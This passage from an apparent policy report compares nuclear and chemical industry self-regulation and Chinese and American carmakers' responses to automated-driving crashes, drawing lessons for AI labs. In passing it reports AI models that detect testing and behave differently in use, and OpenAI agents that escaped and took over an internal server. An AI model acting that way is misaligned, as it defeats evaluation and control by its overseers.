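| Little direct rivalry | Yes, when INPO began | No | No |
| Inspection of every firm to one standard | Yes | From 2005, of management systems | No |
| Penalties within the scheme | Yes | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | No |
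| Regulator in reserve | Yes | For breaking the law, not the codes | Partly |

After the summer's incidents, Congress and federal regulators questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but Chinese state media used the Hugging Face break-in to promote Chinese models. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. The break-in was not an accident of that kind, because some labs could still hope to gain from another lab's failure.

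Competition is the clearest difference between the labs and the early nuclear industry. In 1979 an American utility usually had a regional monopoly, and state regulators let it recover approved costs from customers. It could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a neighboring utility. A lab that delays a model can lose customers within weeks. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts rated competition between AI developers as one of the two most severe of 24 AI risks. INPO survived when some utilities began to compete, which suggests that labs could sustain a similar body, but it doesn't show that they could start one.

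No organization inspects every AI lab from inside and grades them all by the same criteria. The Future of Life Institute compares labs, but mostly from what they publish. INPO's use of inspectors from rival companies would be hard to copy because a visiting engineer could learn research secrets worth far more than anything in a reactor's control room, so independent evaluators would suit AI better.

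The labs have no shared penalties either, and antitrust law would limit any they set up, a problem King and Lenox also noted for chemicals. Insurance might provide a penalty. Trout suggests that governments require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together. He would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. He doesn't expect such a scheme to appear without a mandate. The insurer would also have far less experience than NEIL to base its prices on.

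The US government can act against American labs, as it did when it took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. But no federal agency licenses and inspects frontier models the way the NRC does reactors. The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese lab, though it has not publicly done so over loss of control.

*Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of industry self-regulation failing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme as a failure during the 2008 financial crisis. Electricity companies managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam broke in Tennessee in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

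A regulator that backs up industry self-regulation can also become weaker. An NRC staff paper proposes changes to reactor inspections, partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Removing only paperwork would hardly affect INPO's position, but less inspection would weaken the threat of NRC action that supports it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI moves too fast for inspections every two years, so inspectors would need to work inside a lab permanently. INPO also took about nine years to become powerful enough to help remove a utility's leaders, but Amodei fears a major AI accident within a year.

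Safety is also harder to measure in AI. Inspectors can count a reactor's emergency shutdowns, and their presence does not change how the reactor behaves. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests may not match their behavior in use.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is foreign competition. INPO covered every commercial reactor in the United States, and Chinese reactors could not supply electricity to American customers. When Peach Bottom closed, its customers got their power from other American plants, and INPO inspected the nuclear ones. If a similar American body for AI made a lab hold back a model, customers could download a Chinese model that the body had never inspected.

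Chemicals are closer to AI in this respect because companies sell them across borders. Responsible Care spread to 53 countries, but *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private rules for business, notes that many national associations didn't make it a condition of membership. A company in one country could therefore face much weaker demands than a competitor in another, even though both countries' programmes were called Responsible Care.

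A body like INPO for American AI labs could still reduce the competitive pressure between them. Inspections lasting five to six weeks, like INPO's, would not use up the labs' lead over China.

After Chernobyl in 1986, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which still arranges visits between plants and shares lessons from accidents. They could cooperate partly because Soviet and American plants weren't competing for the same customers. American and Chinese AI labs often are, so they may find it easier to exchange warnings about escaped agents than to let each other's inspectors delay a release.

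## Carmakers after automated-driving crashes in China and the United States

Carmakers resemble AI labs more closely than nuclear utilities do. They compete fiercely in both China and the United States, they update the software in cars they have already sold, and much of their competition is now over automated-driving software.

Engineers classify automated-driving software by level. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a set area, so a company can run it as a robotaxi. In March 2025, three people died in the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using Level 2 software. In October 2023, a Level 4 robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San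 Francisco street.

### Driver assistance at no extra charge

Until 2025, Chinese carmakers mostly sold advanced driver assistance in cars costing more than 200,000 yuan ($28,000). In February 2025, BYD made its system standard on every model above 100,000 yuan and included it on many cheaper ones, according to KrASIA's *After a fatal SU7 crash, China reins in “smart driving” hype*. The cheapest car with the system cost 78,800 yuan, and BYD charged nothing extra for the software.

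Companies saved money on sensors to offer these features at such prices. Lidar, which measures distances with a laser and works in the dark, added at least 1,000 yuan to the cost of a car. Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, sold its first car in 2024 and lost an average of 45,000 yuan per car that year. Its standard SU7 had cameras but no lidar, which came only with the more expensive versions.

### Three deaths and a brief fall in orders

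On the night of 29 March 2025, a standard Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on. AFP's *Fatal Xiaomi crash raises questions about assisted driving tech in China* (2025) reports that the car detected an obstacle at some roadworks and issued a warning. The driver took over, but seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, killing the three university students inside. An industry insider told KrASIA that roadworks at night are a tough test for a camera-only system, but this does not show that lidar would have saved the students.

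Xiaomi's shares fell 5.5% on 1 April, the day it published its first account of the crash, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details*. Much of the public anger was about advertising. *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars* (Li, 2025) quotes a teacher who had been a fan of the SU7 and who called carmakers' claims about smart driving "nothing but lies".

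Orders for Xiaomi's SU7 fell soon after the crash. Bloomberg's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025) gives Citi's figures of 53,000 orders in February, 83,400 in March and 35,600 in April. April's orders were 57% below March's, but March was an unusually good month, and they were a third below February's. Xiaomi was also in a dispute with buyers of the car's racing version, who said the company had misled them about the design of the bonnet. The crash probably explains part of the drop, but these figures aren't enough to tell how much.

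The effect didn't last. On 26 June Xiaomi opened orders for its second model, the YU7, and took 289,000 in the first hour (Hürriyet Daily News, *Xiaomi receives almost 300,000 SUV pre-orders in minutes*). Some of these may have come from SU7 buyers, whom Xiaomi allowed to switch (Fortune, 2025). Even so, Xiaomi's shares reached a record high three months after the crash.

### Beijing's first restrictions

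On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry called in nearly 60 carmakers. In its published statement, the ministry told them to test their systems rigorously, state the limits clearly and stop exaggerating, according to *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025). A person who knew what officials had said at the meeting told Bloomberg that they had also banned self-parking with nobody in the car and test events with customers before a product is final (*China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*). Li Auto and XPeng had each invited thousands of owners to such events.

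The police also warned that executives who misled buyers about assisted driving could face up to two years in prison, and that companies could be fined up to ten times the cost of the advertisement.

Some of these controls began before the crash. On 25 February the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice on software updates, which CMS describes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice required carmakers to report updates to the government before sending them out, and to wait for approval of major ones. Officials had come to see frequent updates as hasty repairs to defective products. The April meeting was partly about enforcing this notice, so the crash led Beijing to tighten an existing policy on software releases.

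### What Xiaomi and its rivals changed

On 4 May Xiaomi renamed "Xiaomi Smart Driving" to "Xiaomi Assisted Driving" (TechNode, 2025). Li Auto, XPeng and Nio also changed their wording, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), which attributes the changes to the ministry's order. Renaming a system may stop some drivers from trusting it too much, but it doesn't change the software.

Tesla's history in China shows that a voluntary change of wording can lapse. In August 2016, after a crash in Beijing that hurt nobody, the company removed "autopilot" and a Chinese term for "self-driving" from its Chinese website, according to Fortune (2016). In early 2025 it launched a product there under a Chinese name that meant "full self-driving", then changed the name in March.

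Xiaomi took almost six months to repair the software. On 19 September 2025 the market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s for a free update, because the driver-assistance system could fail to recognise or handle some extreme situations. The recall covered cars built up to 30 August, which implies that Xiaomi kept making cars with this defect for five months after the crash. Wu (2025), in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, notes that the industry ministry had published a draft safety standard two days earlier. The draft included a roadworks test similar to the fatal crash.

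The most expensive change came in March 2026, when Xiaomi launched a new SU7 with lidar on every version. Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026) reports that material costs rose by about 20,000 yuan per car, while the price rose by 4,000. If Xiaomi sold 240,000 a year, as many as it delivered in 2025, absorbing the difference would cost it 3.8 billion yuan a year, or more than $500 million. Safety accounts for only part of that, since the new car has other improvements.

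No rule required lidar, so Xiaomi seems to have added it voluntarily, but the crash may not have been the reason. The model was two years old and due for an update. Every version of the YU7 had come with lidar since the previous summer, and Xiaomi must have planned that car's hardware before the crash. Xiaomi was also under pressure from a second fatal accident in October 2025, when rescuers couldn't open the doors of a burning SU7. The new car has mechanical door handles. The driver in the October accident had been going 203 km/h, according to City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026), and the case was not about driver assistance.

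### The Chinese rules that followed

Binding technical rules took much longer than the restrictions on advertising. In mid-2026 China approved a mandatory standard for driver assistance that takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard covers the systems' functions, data recording and user training. In September 2026 the government published the final text of its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

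The Supreme People's Court issued new guidance the same month, after drivers complained that assistance systems switched themselves off a second before impact, leaving them to take the blame. Under the guidance, as reported by National Business Daily, a victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer if a defect and the driver's mistake together caused the harm. Judges can also order a carmaker to hand over complete driving data. For self-driving cars, a draft traffic law would make the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is on.

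None of this has stopped the technology from spreading. Beijing changed what companies could say about their software and how they tested it, but Xinhua reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China since the start of 2026 had driver assistance. Data on whether the cars now crash less often would be more useful, but Chinese authorities publish little of it. They have allegedly even censored reports of deadly crashes, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

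### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the first meetings with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Cruise planned to play a video without explaining it, but some officials probably never saw the crucial part because of poor internet connections. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident.

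Cruise's written reports are more damaging to it than its meetings with officials, in which Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that staff meant to mislead. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day report to NHTSA and did not correct this in a report ten days after the accident, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. In November 2024, Cruise accepted a criminal charge over the written report and paid a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million.

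On 24 October 2023, 22 days after the accident, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit after learning about the dragging from another agency. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel's inquiry had wide access, with 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. It examined what Cruise told officials and did not assess whether the cars were safe. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that General Motors was one of the law firm's clients. Smith (2024) noted that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors. By contrast, METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI covered the agents' behavior but not the company's.

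### General Motors leaves and Waymo grows

Cruise began a cautious return in 2024, with people behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. On the scale of response, an exit for commercial reasons does not count as costly restraint, even if the crash led to it.

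Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and was Cruise's main rival, did not slow down. It won permission to expand in California in March 2024, five months after the accident. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo also recalled software after minor collisions of its own and published research on its safety. In a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, but its record gave it a reason to distinguish itself from Cruise rather than suspend its own service.

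Tesla moved towards robotaxis while General Motors was moving away from them. In June 2025 Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. It had recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add more warnings to its Autopilot system, but that recall followed a federal investigation that began in 2021, not the Cruise accident.

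American rules on automated driving changed less than the Chinese ones. NHTSA had required reports of crashes involving automated systems since 2021, which is why Cruise's omission could be a crime. In 2025 it relaxed the requirement, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. California tightened its law slightly, and since July 2026 police in the state have been able to issue a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

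### Uber in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. An Uber car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

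Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, a week before Arizona's governor suspended them in his state. Toyota and then the chipmaker Nvidia paused their own tests, although neither had been involved. Waymo's chief executive said he was confident that its cars would have handled the situation. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, with two people in each car, and handed over its self-driving business to a start-up in December 2020.

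The pauses by Toyota and Nvidia are the only clear case here of companies restraining themselves after someone else's accident. They gave up little by pausing, because neither was selling rides. By 2023, Waymo had paying customers and a chance to win over Cruise's customers. This suggests companies find it easiest to stop together before they have much to sell, a stage the frontier labs passed years ago.

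### Who moved first

| Case | Time after the crash | Step | Who moved | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 1 day | Uber stopped road tests | Company | 4. Costly restraint |
| Uber | Within 10 days | Toyota and Nvidia paused tests | Rivals | 4. Costly restraint, at low cost |
| Cruise | 1 day | Cruise briefed officials without mentioning the dragging | Company | None |
| Cruise | 22 days | California suspended the permit | State | Not a company response |
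| Cruise | 24 days | Cruise stopped driverless cars nationwide | Company, under pressure | 4. Costly restraint |
| Cruise | 4 months | Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's report | Company, under pressure | 2. Disclosure |
| Xiaomi | 3 days | Xiaomi published its first account | Company | 2. Disclosure |
| Xiaomi | 18 days | The ministry restricted advertising and testing | State | Not a company response |
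| Xiaomi | 5 weeks | Xiaomi dropped "smart driving" | Company, on state orders | 1. Statement |
| Xiaomi | 6 months | Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars | Company and regulator | 3. Changed practice |
| Xiaomi | 12 months | Xiaomi put lidar in every new SU7 | Company | 3. Changed practice |

Both governments acted within about three weeks. California punished one company and left its rivals free to take over the market, while Beijing put every carmaker under the same restrictions and let Xiaomi keep selling. Some of the difference comes from the cases themselves, because Cruise had withheld facts and ran cars without drivers, whereas the SU7's driver was legally responsible for watching the road. With one main case from each country, it is hard to separate the effects of the two systems from those of the two accidents.

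### What carries over to AI labs

The Chinese case is evidence against the claim that Beijing will never restrain an industry it wants to lead. Officials made carmakers wait for approval of major software updates, a check that Chinese frontier labs do not appear to face before training or releasing a model. The case also supports Kyle Chan's expectation that Beijing will act once it sees a danger as domestic. But every company selling cars in China, including Tesla, had to follow the same rules, so none fell behind its competitors there. If Beijing delayed Moonshot and DeepSeek, American labs could still gain on them abroad.

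Cruise lost its permit partly because officials learned of the dragging from someone else, which gives labs a reason to be candid. OpenAI faced the same risk of officials hearing from others after the Hugging Face break-in. That incentive is much weaker when the company holds the only record. A passer-by can film a robotaxi, but nobody outside OpenAI would have seen its agents taking over an internal server.

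The experiences of Cruise and Uber also give some support to labs' fear of stopping alone. Both companies halted their cars for months and later left the business, while Waymo continued. However, Cruise's halt was largely involuntary, and both companies were losing money heavily before their accidents. OpenAI's two-week pause was also far shorter than either halt.

The danger from AI agents is harder to measure than the danger from automated cars. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a robotaxi fleet would have to drive some 250 million miles without a death before its owner could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Miles and deaths can be counted, though, and smaller collisions provide evidence sooner. Nobody has agreed on which events to count for escaped AI agents, or what to divide that count by to get a rate.

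Cars are also easier to fix after release than AI models. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off its roads with one order, and Xiaomi could send a correction to 116,887 vehicles. Neither is possible for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
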